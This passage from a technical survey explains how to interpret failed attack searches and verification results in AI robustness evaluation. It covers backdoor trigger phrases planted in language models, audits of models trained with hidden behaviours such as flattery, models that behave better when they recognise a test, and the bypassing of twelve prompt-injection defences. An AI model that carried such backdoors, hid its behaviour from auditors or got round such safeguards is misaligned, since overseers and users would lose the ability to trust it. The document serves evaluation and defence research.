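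Another option is to train the model to drop its safeguards when a secret phrase appears. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, did this with five models and invited teams to find the phrases. A second model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The scores summed over the five models were 12.0 without a phrase and −37.7 with the planted phrases. The test clearly separated capable searches from incapable ones. The best of the twelve teams reached −33.4, while the two worst scored 11.6 and 12.7, about the same as using no phrase.

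On the development data, the baseline of random phrases moved the total from 12.6 to 4.2, about 17% of the way to the planted phrases' score. An evaluator who counted any increase in harmful answers as success would have credited the searches with an effect that random text also had.

A secret phrase, however, is a poor imitation of a natural weakness. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are about 3 × 10^22 possible five-piece phrases. If the model behaves normally until the whole phrase appears, a search that uses only the model's answers has nothing to guide it. We would learn little from its failure about whether it can find weaknesses where the answers change gradually as an attack gets closer to succeeding. An earlier version of the same system, with a known failure that the developers have since repaired, might be a better reference because the weakness would be natural.

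Planting can also leave traces that make the solution too easy to find. The two best teams in Rando and colleagues' competition compared the five models and used the differences to narrow their searches. An attacker would rarely have such closely matched models to compare. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests a method for recovering planted phrases from a model's parameters, and adds decoys to deal with a similar problem. The decoys share some of the secret phrase's wording and received similar training, but leave the model's behaviour honest. A method that detects only unusual training will pick up the decoys as well.

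How a solution is planted can greatly affect how often a search finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and had an AI agent try to identify them. This tests audits rather than attacks on safeguards, but the hidden behaviours serve the same purpose as a planted solution. The agent identified the behaviour 51.3% of the time in the easiest type of model, which had learned it from documents describing it. The rate fell to 22.2% in the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. With nine of the twelve extra tools, the agent did worse on the hardest type than it did with ordinary conversation. An evaluator who planted weaknesses in only one way could therefore choose the wrong search method. Sheshadri and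 colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

Developers should not tune the search on the planted solutions they use to score it. In one *MLRC-Bench* (2025) task, for example, participants develop their methods on a model with five known trigger phrases, and the organisers score those methods on models with dozens of secret ones.

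The score should depend on whether the text found by the search produces the target output, not on whether it matches the planted text. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which participants had to recover phrases that made a model produce particular outputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best methods scored about 0.16 for resemblance to the planted phrases, no better than randomly sampled sentences. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for the same challenge, with about 0.17 for the best methods and 0.14 for random sampling. Yet phrases that nobody had planted also produced the outputs, and scoring by resemblance would count finding them as a search failure.

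Unplanned solutions still need checking, because they may not depend on the planted weakness. *CyberDualEval* (2026), which tests whether models can exploit software flaws, runs each submitted program on both a vulnerable and a repaired copy of the target. An evaluator of a safeguard could do the same by replaying every successful text on the ordinary defended system. A text that works only on the weakened copy shows that the search found the added weakness. If it also works on the ordinary system and meets the original constraints, it is a successful attack on the real safeguard.

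## Proving that no solution exists

Even a search that passes a planted test checks only some of the permitted inputs. To show that no solution exists, an evaluator needs an argument that covers all of them. Such an argument is always available for linear constraints, but for neural networks it may take more computation than is feasible.

### Linear constraints

Suppose x must be at most 1 and at least 2. The second constraint is the same as −x ≤ −2, and adding it to x ≤ 1 gives 0 ≤ −1. Any x that met both constraints would make this false statement true, so no such x exists.

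With more constraints, you may need to multiply some of them before adding. Take x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4, x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≥ 1.5. Any two of these can hold together, but the second plus twice the third gives x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 5, which contradicts the first. The multipliers 1, 1 and 2 are the whole certificate, and anyone can check them with arithmetic.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that multipliers like these exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The constraints can be written as Ax ≤ b, with one row of the matrix A for each constraint. Then either some x satisfies Ax ≤ b, or there are nonnegative multipliers y with yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0, but not both. In the example, yᵀb is 4 − 2 − 3 = −1.

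### When a grid is a proof

When the violation is a curved function of x, an evaluator can sometimes turn a finite search into a proof by bounding how much the violation can change between the points searched. Suppose it changes by at most L per unit of x. The evaluator divides the range of x into intervals of width h and measures the violation at each midpoint. Every x lies within h/2 of a midpoint, so its violation is at most L·h/2 below a measured value. If the lowest measured value exceeds L·h/2, the violation is positive everywhere in the range and the region is empty.

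The second curve in the introduction, which has no solution, is steepest at x = 1.5, where its slope is 7.8, so L = 7.8. Its lowest value is just under 0.095. With h = 0.02, L·h/2 is 0.078, which is below that minimum, so 150 measurements prove that the region is empty. With h = 0.03, L·h/2 is 0.117, which is above the minimum, and the method is inconclusive even though the region is empty.

The evaluator has to derive L, because measuring slopes at sampled points can miss the steepest one. An evaluator who measured slopes only between −1.2 and 1.2 would find a maximum of about 2.4 and accept a grid spacing of 0.075, which would prove nothing about the steeper ends of the range.

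The number of cells needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the slope bound and lowest value stay the same, and distance is measured by the largest change in any variable, d variables need about 150^d cells. That is 76 billion cells for five variables and about 10^6,685 for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image.

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves a similar result for paraphrases that might fool a text classifier. In the paper's simplified local model, a failed search is evidence of robustness if its candidates leave no large gaps. If the distance from every point in a slightly smaller region to the nearest candidate is at most 5% of the perturbation limit, the failure certifies robustness up to 90% of that limit. With random sampling, the number of candidates needed for this coverage grows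 exponentially with the number of directions. The result also depends on a linear approximation around the original text, so it does not certify a real classifier against all paraphrases.

Exhaustive search is simpler when the region is finite. If an attacker may keep each of ten words or replace it with one of four listed synonyms, there are 5^10 possible texts, or about 9.8 million. If none of them succeeds when tested, that proves no attack exists using those synonyms, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same text.

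### Bounding and splitting a neural network

A grid is wasteful because it applies one worst-case slope everywhere. The proof in the introduction divided the range into only two pieces because it used the curve's formula. Neural network verifiers similarly use the network's formula.

*SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), describes verification as a minimisation problem. For each wrong class, the verifier minimises the difference between the correct class's score and that class's score over all inputs within the perturbation limit. If every minimum is above zero, no permitted input changes the label.

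Many of these networks consist mainly of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. One artificial example is a network with two such units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), where x is the attacker's change to the input. The margin is 0.6 − a − b, and the perturbation limit is 0.5.

Interval bounding, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a range for each unit separately. Here a and b each lie between 0 and 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.4. This bound is negative, so it does not rule out an attack. It is too low because it allows both units to reach 0.5 at once, which no single x can cause.

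Splitting the range at zero fixes this. When x is zero or more, b is zero and the margin is at least 0.1. When x is zero or less, a is zero and the margin is again at least 0.1. Both pieces are empty, so the region is empty. Branch and bound keeps splitting any piece whose bound is still inconclusive.

A ReLU network is linear once a verifier has fixed which units are on. If the perturbation limit is also linear, such as a cap on the change to each pixel, Farkas' lemma applies to each combination of on and off units. The difficulty is that 50 undecided units can produce 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15, although good bounds usually eliminate many at once.

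Mixed-integer programming puts the same choices into a single problem. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing When to Stop*, use a common encoding for a unit with input z and output s = max(0, z). It adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, along with four linear constraints:

s ≥ 0, s ≥ z, s ≤ u·δ, s ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

Here l and u are lower and upper bounds on z. The constraints force s to equal z when δ is 1 and to be zero when δ is 0. A solver searches over the values of δ and uses linear bounds to eliminate whole groups of them. Letting δ take fractional values gives one such bound. In the two-unit example this bound is 0.1, which is exact, so the solver does not need to split.

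Errors in l and u can produce a false proof. If z can fall to −0.5 but the evaluator enters −0.3 for l, the constraints exclude every input that puts z below −0.3. The solver may then correctly report that the encoded problem has no solution, even though the real problem has many.

Li and colleagues call a verifier complete if its failure to certify an input guarantees that an adversarial example exists. An incomplete verifier may fail only because its bounds are loose. Interval bounding is incomplete, while branch and bound can be complete if it runs to the end. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Li and colleagues also say that most incomplete methods cannot certify high robustness for networks whose defences were not designed with verification in mind. A loose bound on such a network is therefore weak evidence against the defence.

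### Adding a detector

A detector adds another constraint on the same input. If the perturbation limit in the two-unit example rises to 1, the attacker can choose x = 0.8, which lowers the margin to −0.2 and fools the classifier. Suppose a detector computes g = a + b − 0.4 and rejects any input with a positive score. It rejects x = 0.8, where g is 0.4, and accepts x = 0, which does not fool the classifier.

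Each constraint can be met on its own, but adding the two shows that no input meets both. An input that fooled the classifier and passed the detector would make the margin plus g zero or less, yet this sum is 0.2 for every x. The multipliers are both 1.

Adding violations together can mislead a search, as the three-candidate example showed, but it is safe in a proof. If some weighted sum of the violations, with no negative weights, is positive throughout a region, that region contains no solution. The converse can fail for non-convex problems. Candidates A and B from that example have violations (−3, 2) and (2, −3), so neither meets both constraints, yet no single weight λ makes c1 + λ·c2 positive for both. Splitting the region to separate A from B solves this because each part can use its own weight, with λ = 2 ruling out A and λ = 0.5 ruling out B.

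For a real system, the verifier needs an exact description of the detector, including any processing that comes before it. VNN-LIB, the standard format for such questions, now makes this easier to write down. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), version 2.0 of the format allows a question to refer to several networks, which version 1.0 did not. An evaluator could ask for one input on which some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one and the detector's score is at or below its threshold.

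### Found, proved empty or unknown

| Outcome | What the evaluator has | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Solution found | An input that passes every check on the real system | The region is not empty |
| Proved empty | A completed proof with valid bounds | No input meets the stated constraints |
| Unknown | A timeout, a crash, a loose bound, a failed attack or a report of local infeasibility | The region may or may not be empty |

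A timeout belongs in the last row no matter how close the verifier came to finishing. If it has proved 999 of 1,000 pieces empty, the remaining piece may still contain a solution. A nonlinear solver's report of local infeasibility belongs there too, because it applies only near the point where the solver stopped.

Some tools print "unsat", the usual term for "proved empty", without a proof. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples a network's outputs and refines the most extreme ones. If the range it finds contains no violation, it returns "unsat". Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, since the true range may be wider than the sampled one. An evaluator should count them as unknown.

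The competition's scoring discourages guessing. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. However, the organisers usually do not know the correct answer. When tools disagree, the proof stands unless the claimed counterexample passes a check. A false proof that no other tool refutes can therefore earn full points.

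### A three-way tally from 2019

Wang and colleagues used all three outcomes to interpret an attack that had found nothing. They studied models that output a sequence, such as an image caption, and looked for small changes to an image that would make the sequence longer. One of their models listed the digits in images containing one to three handwritten digits. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1 and changes limited to 0.001, 0.005 or 0.01, neither 10,000 random changes per image nor 10,000 gradient steps lengthened any output.

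Wang and colleagues then gave a mixed-integer solver 30 minutes per image. At small limits, the solver could prove that a longer output did not exist, so the null result was correct for those images. At large limits, attacks succeeded. At intermediate limits, the solver timed out on many images, which they plotted as a separate "unknown" group.

Reporting the unknowns gives a range for the true robust share. Suppose a solver proves 40 of 100 images robust, an attack breaks 25, and the solver times out on the other 35. The robust share is then between 40% and 75%. An evaluation that used only the attack would have reported 75%, and one that used only the solver could have guaranteed no more than 40%.

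The same study contains an unresolved null result. On Show-and-Tell, a larger captioning model, the attacks made only one of 500 images produce a caption longer than 20 words, at a limit of 0.5. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's strong bias towards short captions and to saturated units in the part of the model that generates them. The bias suggests that solutions are rare, but saturated units often make gradients uninformative, so they could equally explain a search failure. They ran their verifier only on the digit model.

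### How large a network can a verifier handle?

In 2020, Li and colleagues listed complete verifiers as scaling only to networks for CIFAR-10. Recent verification competitions have included much larger networks, such as VGGNet16, which appeared in both 2025 and 2026 and was the largest network in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in all.

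| Problem set, 2026 | Parameters | Inputs that may vary |
|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU, stability of a controller | 275 | 6 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT, image classification | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Tiny ImageNet, image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
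| VGGNet16, image classification | 138 million | 150,000 |

These are the sizes that tools attempted, and a verifier may still time out on many of the problems. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, because a large network can be easy to verify if the perturbation limit is tiny, and every tool can fail on a small network if thousands of units are undecided. For text, safeNLP's 4,000 parameters are far fewer than a modern language model's, so an evaluator who finds no attack on a language-model safeguard should not expect a verifier to determine whether one exists against the whole system.

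### Testing the verifiers

A planted solution tests whether a search can find a solution that exists. To test a verifier, an evaluator also needs problems known to have no solution. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built 225 such problems in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, each with a mathematical proof of robustness that does not depend on any of the verifiers tested.

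One of their methods uses pairs of units like those in the two-unit example. Each unit can switch on or off within the perturbation limit, but at least one in every pair is always on. A verifier that treats the units separately doesn't account for this, so its bound is loose. Another method computes the smallest change that would fool a network and sets the perturbation limit just below it, so a proof needs nearly exact bounds to succeed.

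Troxell and colleagues gave five verifiers ten minutes for each problem. The table shows how many problems each tool correctly proved robust.

| Verifier | Paired units (14) | Limit just below the smallest successful change (31) | All problems (225) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 13 | 19 | 193 |
| NeuralSAT | 6 | 27 | 188 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 19 | 160 |
| Marabou | 2 | 19 | 122 |
| nnenum | Not supported | 24 | 105 |

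The totals partly reflect which designs each tool supports. All the tests ran on CPUs, although several of these tools can use GPUs. None of the 225 problems had a solution, but the tool with the highest total failed to prove this for 32 of them. That tool was also not the best at either type shown separately. It is therefore worth running several verifiers on the same problem, since one valid proof is enough.

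Some of the failures were wrong answers, with several verifiers reporting counterexamples to problems that have none, mostly because of numerical tolerances. This happened, for example, when the limit on the input change was 99.9% of the smallest change that would fool the network. An evaluator can catch this error by running the reported input through the network.

A false proof is harder to catch because it leaves no input to check. The 225 robust problems could not have exposed one, since a program that always answered "robust" would have gotten all 225 right. Troxell and colleagues found false proofs only when they separately tested problems that do have solutions. A popular verifier reported that some of these problems were robust because of a bug in how it handled "or" conditions. Robustness questions routinely use such conditions because an attack succeeds if it produces any wrong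 class. The developers have since fixed the bug.

Verifiers are large programs, and their developers change them often. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to build vibecheck in two months, and it came second in 2026. An evaluator who needs a dependable certificate should prefer a tool that exports proofs a separate, simpler program can check, such as Farkas multipliers for each piece.

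### What a certificate covers

A correct certificate stays valid if the evaluator tightens a constraint, since tightening can't add inputs to an empty region. It no longer applies if anyone loosens one, for example by letting the detector reject fewer inputs. It also can't make up for constraints that describe the wrong attacker. Zaro's proof, for example, assumed that features were fixed when a real attacker might influence them.

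The certificate also applies only to the exact model that was verified. The proof no longer holds if further training changes the parameters, or if the deployed version stores them with fewer digits or resizes images differently before classifying them.

A subtler limit is that many verifiers prove results for exact real arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds at every step. Even if a proof shows that the margin never falls below 0.00001, rounding could still push the computed margin below zero.

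Ladner and colleagues changed the competition's rules in 2026 because of this problem. Earlier competitions had accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, which enlarged the region. One tool could then correctly prove that the original problem had no solution while another found a "solution" to the enlarged one. The new rules require the input to meet its constraints exactly. If the network's output misses its constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but the organisers do not treat the result as refuting another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference computation also rounds, so the status of borderline cases can depend on the software that runs the network.

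A practical remedy is to prove that the margin stays above a value much larger than any plausible rounding error, rather than just above zero. The grid proof for the second curve does this by guaranteeing a violation of at least 0.016 everywhere.

### When a null result implies too much

Even without a certificate, an evaluator can ask what else would have to be true if a null result were correct. Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) answers this for detectors by proving that a classifier and detector that are robust up to distance ε could be used to build a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 and never rejects an input.

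The new classifier receives an input z, which an attacker may have altered. It searches all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns the original classifier's label for that input. Suppose z is within ε/2 of a natural image x, and the defended system is robust at x. The system then accepts x and labels it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x.

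- The search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it.
- Whatever it finds is within ε/2 of z, and therefore within ε of x. The detector accepts it, so its label is correct.

The new classifier is impractical because its search has to be exhaustive, but it is still useful for checking surprising claims. Yun and colleagues' detector kept a robust accuracy of 97.62% at a limit of 8/255 against an attack that ignored the detector. If that were the true robust accuracy and the detector rejected 5% of harmless images, a classifier with a robust accuracy of roughly 93% at 4/255 would have to exist. If no known classifier comes close, the evaluator has good reason to suspect a search failure. In this case, most of the 97.62% did come from search failure.

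The reduction cannot show that a null result is wrong. People label slightly altered photographs correctly, so a very robust classifier is possible, and the one in the proof may exist even if no one knows how to make it fast. The reduction also gives no reason to doubt a detector whose reported accuracy is no better than what known classifiers achieve at half the limit, though a better attack may still break that detector.

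The argument also depends on a distance measure under which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Limits on pixel changes meet this condition, but a judge's verdict that two texts mean the same does not, because two small wording changes that are each acceptable alone can together change the meaning. The reduction therefore does not apply directly to safeguards whose constraints depend on such a judge.

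## Weighing a null result that is not a proof

When a verifier times out or cannot handle the system, the evaluator has only a null result and some idea of how good the search was, expressed as the search power d. Bayes' rule combines these with the prior p, the probability of a solution before the search ran, to give the probability that a solution exists.

Suppose an evaluator has 100 similar problems, 80 of them with a solution, and runs a search with a power of 0.9 on each. The search finds 72 witnesses and misses 8 solutions. It also finds nothing on the 20 problems that have no solution. Of the 28 null results, 8 hide a solution, or 29%. In general, the probability that a solution exists after a failed search is

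p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

With the same prior of 0.8, a null result should lower a reader's probability only to 0.75 if the attack's power is 0.26, and to 0.79 if it is 0.04. These powers are the planted-solution scores of the original attacks on ML-LOO and on Sarkar and colleagues' training method, respectively.

Using a planted-solution score as d is an assumption that can be badly wrong. EMPIR's original attack had a perfect score, so the formula would give a probability of zero, yet the evaluation was flawed. The opposite error occurred with the Honeypot defence, where an attack found a witness for every image but still failed the planted test.

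An easy test can also overstate an attack's power. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model agents against published image-classifier defences, both in their original research code and in 24 simplified versions written for teaching. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, broke 75% of the simplified defences and 13% of the real ones. If the prior probability that a defence is breakable were 0.8, a failure by this agent would lower it to 0.50 assuming a power of 0.75, but only to 0.78 assuming a power of 0.13. The 13% is a lower bound on the agent's power against breakable defences, because some of the real ones may have had no weakness. Another agent did better on the real code (21%) and worse on the simplified code (54%), so the easy test ranked the two agents in the wrong order.

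### When a second search adds something

If a second search also has a power of 0.9 and its misses are independent of the first search's, another failure lowers the probability from 0.29 to 0.04. If the second search fails for the same reason as the first, the probability stays at 0.29, because the second search would have missed any solution that the first one missed.

Most pairs of searches fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a fault that makes every run fail, such as a broken gradient, and bad luck with the starting point accounts for the other five percentage points of misses. The table shows the probability, after repeated failures, that a solution exists.

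| Failed searches | All misses independent | Half of misses from a shared fault | All misses from a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.00004 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

In the middle column, further runs never bring the probability below 0.17. Each failure also makes it more likely that the search is faulty. If a fault is equally likely with and without a solution, the probability of a fault rises from 5% to 18% after one null result and to 21% after two.

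Search planners at sea use the same calculation. After four searches had failed to find an airliner lost over the Atlantic in 2009, Stone, Keller and colleagues estimated where it was likely to be (*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, 2014). They represented the possible locations by 75,000 points. For each failed search, they multiplied every point's probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. The formula above has only two possibilities: either a solution exists and the search misses it with probability 1 − d, or no solution exists.

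In one of the four searches, crews listened for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders. Welsh pointed out in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) that this search seems to have covered the crash site, but the beacons had failed. More listening in the same area would have found nothing. Stone's team had given the French investigators two maps, one for working beacons and one for failed beacons. In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), they agreed that a single calculation covering both possibilities would have been better. A later search with different equipment found the wreck within a week.

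An evaluator can do the equivalent of switching equipment by running a search that the suspected fault would not affect, such as a gradient-free attack or one by a human tester.

### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security company, and says that the mathematics is elementary. She compares two hypotheses, that the model's risk is elevated and that it is acceptable. The test procedure elicits harm with probability q1 if the risk is elevated and q0 if it is acceptable. If n independent trials produce no harm, the odds that the risk is elevated are multiplied by

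[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n

When the question is whether a solution exists, q1 is the search power d. If the evaluator checks every witness against every constraint, no search can succeed when there is no solution, so q0 is zero and the ratio for one search is 1 − d. A prior of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by a ratio of 0.1 gives odds of 0.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.29 as before.

If a judge sometimes accepts false witnesses, q0 is above zero and a null result is weaker evidence. With q1 at 0.9 and q0 at 0.5, the ratio is 0.2 and the probability falls only to 0.44. In one of Kaur's illustrations, five failures of a procedure with q1 at 0.9 and q0 at 0.85 are slightly weaker evidence than one failure of a procedure with q1 at 0.9 and q0 at 0.1. To judge how informative a null result is, the evaluator therefore needs to know how often the procedure reports success against sound systems,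 not just its success rate against weak ones.

Kaur proposes measuring q1 on a positive control, a reference model known to have the harmful capability. She says almost no laboratory reports this rate, although many already build such models. The measurement would overstate q1 if the model under test, unlike the reference model, behaved better when it recognised a test.

How small the ratio must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, Kaur's rule permits deployment only when the odds of elevated risk are at most 1 to 100. If the odds start at 4 to 1, the null results must multiply them by 0.0025 or less. That requires three independent searches, each with a power of 0.9, or a single search with a power of 0.9975.

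### A campaign is one trial

The exponent n is easy to inflate. If an expert sends a model 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial because they are not independent. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

The 100 messages still count because a longer campaign is more likely to succeed, which raises q1. If a campaign of 100 messages has a power of 0.6, its failure multiplies the odds by 0.4. An evaluator who treated each message as an independent trial with a power of 0.6 would multiply them by 0.4^100, or about 10^−40.

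Rerunning an attack with a new seed does not always produce an independent result, as AutoAttack's repeated failures on ten of Pan and colleagues' images showed. Failures on different images may not be independent either. The error in the evaluation of Sarkar and colleagues' method affected the attack on every image, so the hundreds of failures largely had the same cause.

Benchmarks with fixed prompts have a milder version of this problem because their creators often write many prompts from one template. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur calls this a rough guide and recommends a statistical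 model of the dependence for formal bounds.

The unit counted must also match the claim. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer worse than a fixed refusal. The model answered each prompt five times, but the card did not report how many answers were bad. Kaur notes that the result supports an estimate of the share of risky prompts, while users would be more interested in the share of harmful answers.

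### What zero successes can bound

If each independent trial succeeds with probability r, the chance of no successes in n trials is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives a 95% upper bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n. For 0 successes in 520 trials, the exact bound is 0.57% and the approximation gives 0.58%.

| Trials without a success | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
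|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | 25% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

The row for 12 trials applies to a result from Shkolnikov, whose adaptive attackers tried 12 times to get the defended system to authorise an action and failed every time. Alone, this is compatible with a success rate as high as about one in five, and the bound would be looser if the attempts shared a weakness. Shkolnikov also used exhaustive enumeration to check the rule that blocks such actions.

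Dependence between prompts can loosen the bound considerably. If the 520 prompts were 26 variants of each of 20 ideas, and all variants of an idea succeeded or failed together, there would be only 20 independent trials and the bound would be 13.9%.

The bound applies to the success rate of the procedure the evaluator sampled, not to the probability that a solution exists. Many solutions could exist even if the success rate is below 0.57%. At a rate of 0.5%, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would have a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who chose inputs differently might succeed on the first attempt.

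Kaur makes the second point formally. If harm occurs only in a region that the test almost never samples, a test that finds no harm sets no upper bound on how often other users reach that region. She compared two common benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within a benchmark were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Kaur acknowledges that this is little evidence about attackers, because the real queries came from ordinary use.

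Clean results can still be strong evidence about rates. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and the higher rate starts with a probability of 0.8, a clean run of 520 prompts lowers that probability to 0.23. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run lowers it only to 0.76. Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether, since they can support claims about common failures but would have to be impractically large to support claims about very rare ones.

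### Where the prior comes from

The prior has to describe the same event as the search. "This image has an adversarial example within the limit" and "the published robust accuracy is far too high" are different claims, since an evaluation can miss adversarial examples for a few images and still report nearly the right accuracy. The history of published defences is mostly evidence about the second claim.

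That history is discouraging, but it is not enough to calculate what share of defences can be broken. According to Carlini, Rando and colleagues, later work has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples to be ineffective. They also identified 211 distinct defences with public code. If thirty of these were among the defences shown to be ineffective, about 14% would have a published break. The true share of breakable defences could be much higher, because researchers may never have seriously attacked most of the others. Nearly all the defences that researchers attacked and wrote about were broken, but researchers have little reason to publish a failed attack.

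Even a successful attack on a single defence is hard to publish. Carlini, Rando and colleagues say the field does not usually regard it as a research contribution, so papers tend to report breaking eight, ten or thirteen defences at a time. Researchers might leave out a defence they failed to break.

### Twelve language-model defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* is the most prominent recent collection of overturned null results. A team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations released it in October 2025 and later presented it at USENIX Security. They re-tested twelve defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

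| Approach | Defences | Attack success under stronger search |
|---|---|---|
| Wording added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more for each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more for each |
| A separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check on the model's behaviour | MELON | 95% |
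| A hidden check on the model's behaviour | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

The team checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated searches sometimes exploited the scoring instead of breaking the defence. The rates come from different benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The rates also depend on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence.

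Knowledge of a defence can make an attack search more effective. Against MELON, a search without any information about the defence succeeded in 76% of cases, while one with access to the paper and code succeeded in 95%.

The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, at least one participant succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. The search's null results, about nine in total, were therefore all search failures. This gives a rare estimate of the search's power on natural solutions. If its power were also 0.69 elsewhere, a null result would lower a prior of 0.8 that an attack exists only to 0.55.

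The comparison overstates the humans' advantage, because many people worked on each scenario separately, while the search had one run of up to 800 queries per scenario, which is one trial by Kaur's count. The best individual who attempted all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75% of them. The team expects several independent runs to help the search considerably, because its results varied a lot from run to run.

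The contest also shows that a low success rate does not mean that no successful attack exists. Against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 0.3% of submissions succeeded. At that rate, a hundred independent submissions would all fail 74% of the time. The printed rate for a few models is 0.0%. If participants beat every challenge, as claimed, rounding must have hidden a small number of successes.

Other groups have reported similar reversals. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants read the code of Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defence, and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes a case from image classification. The developers of the AAA defence changed it after a reviewer pointed out that an attacker could reverse the search direction, and they claimed that the new version resisted adaptive attacks. But a simple attack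 that alternates between the two directions exploits it.

### Does the record exaggerate?

Researchers are likely to attack defences they expect to break. If the twelve defences were a random sample, breaking all twelve would give a 95% lower bound of 78% on the share of similar defences that are breakable. If researchers were four times as likely to pick a breakable defence as a sound one, the odds corresponding to that bound would have to be divided by four, lowering the bound to 47%.

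*The Attacker Moves Second* tests a selected set of defences. It leaves out those, such as CaMeL, that plan an agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted text. The team explains that its attack is guaranteed to fail against them in most of the selected scenarios because the injected text cannot alter the plan. In those scenarios, an argument would have supported a null result, in addition to the failed search. The team adds that such defences suit a limited range of tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful.

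Selection may also understate how easily defences break, because the twelve were well known and an average unpublished safeguard may be weaker. The team also says it chose them to cover a wide range of techniques. Selection is therefore a good reason to doubt a prior of 0.95 for every new defence, but it does little to justify trusting a near-zero success rate from a fixed set of attacks.

Adversarial training is the main exception to the record. In the strongest form, developers search for new adversarial examples throughout training and train the model on them. Later attacks, including Pan and colleagues' improved search, have only slightly reduced the reported robustness of image classifiers trained this way. *The Attacker Moves Second* makes the same exception, but only for the kinds of attack used in training. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign also train on attacks, but mostly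 on ones prepared in advance, and all three failed.

Counting only distinct defences understates this exception. Carlini, Rando and colleagues found dozens of variants of adversarial training and included only one or a few, because an attack on one would probably work on the others. Counting every variant would make published defences look much more durable.

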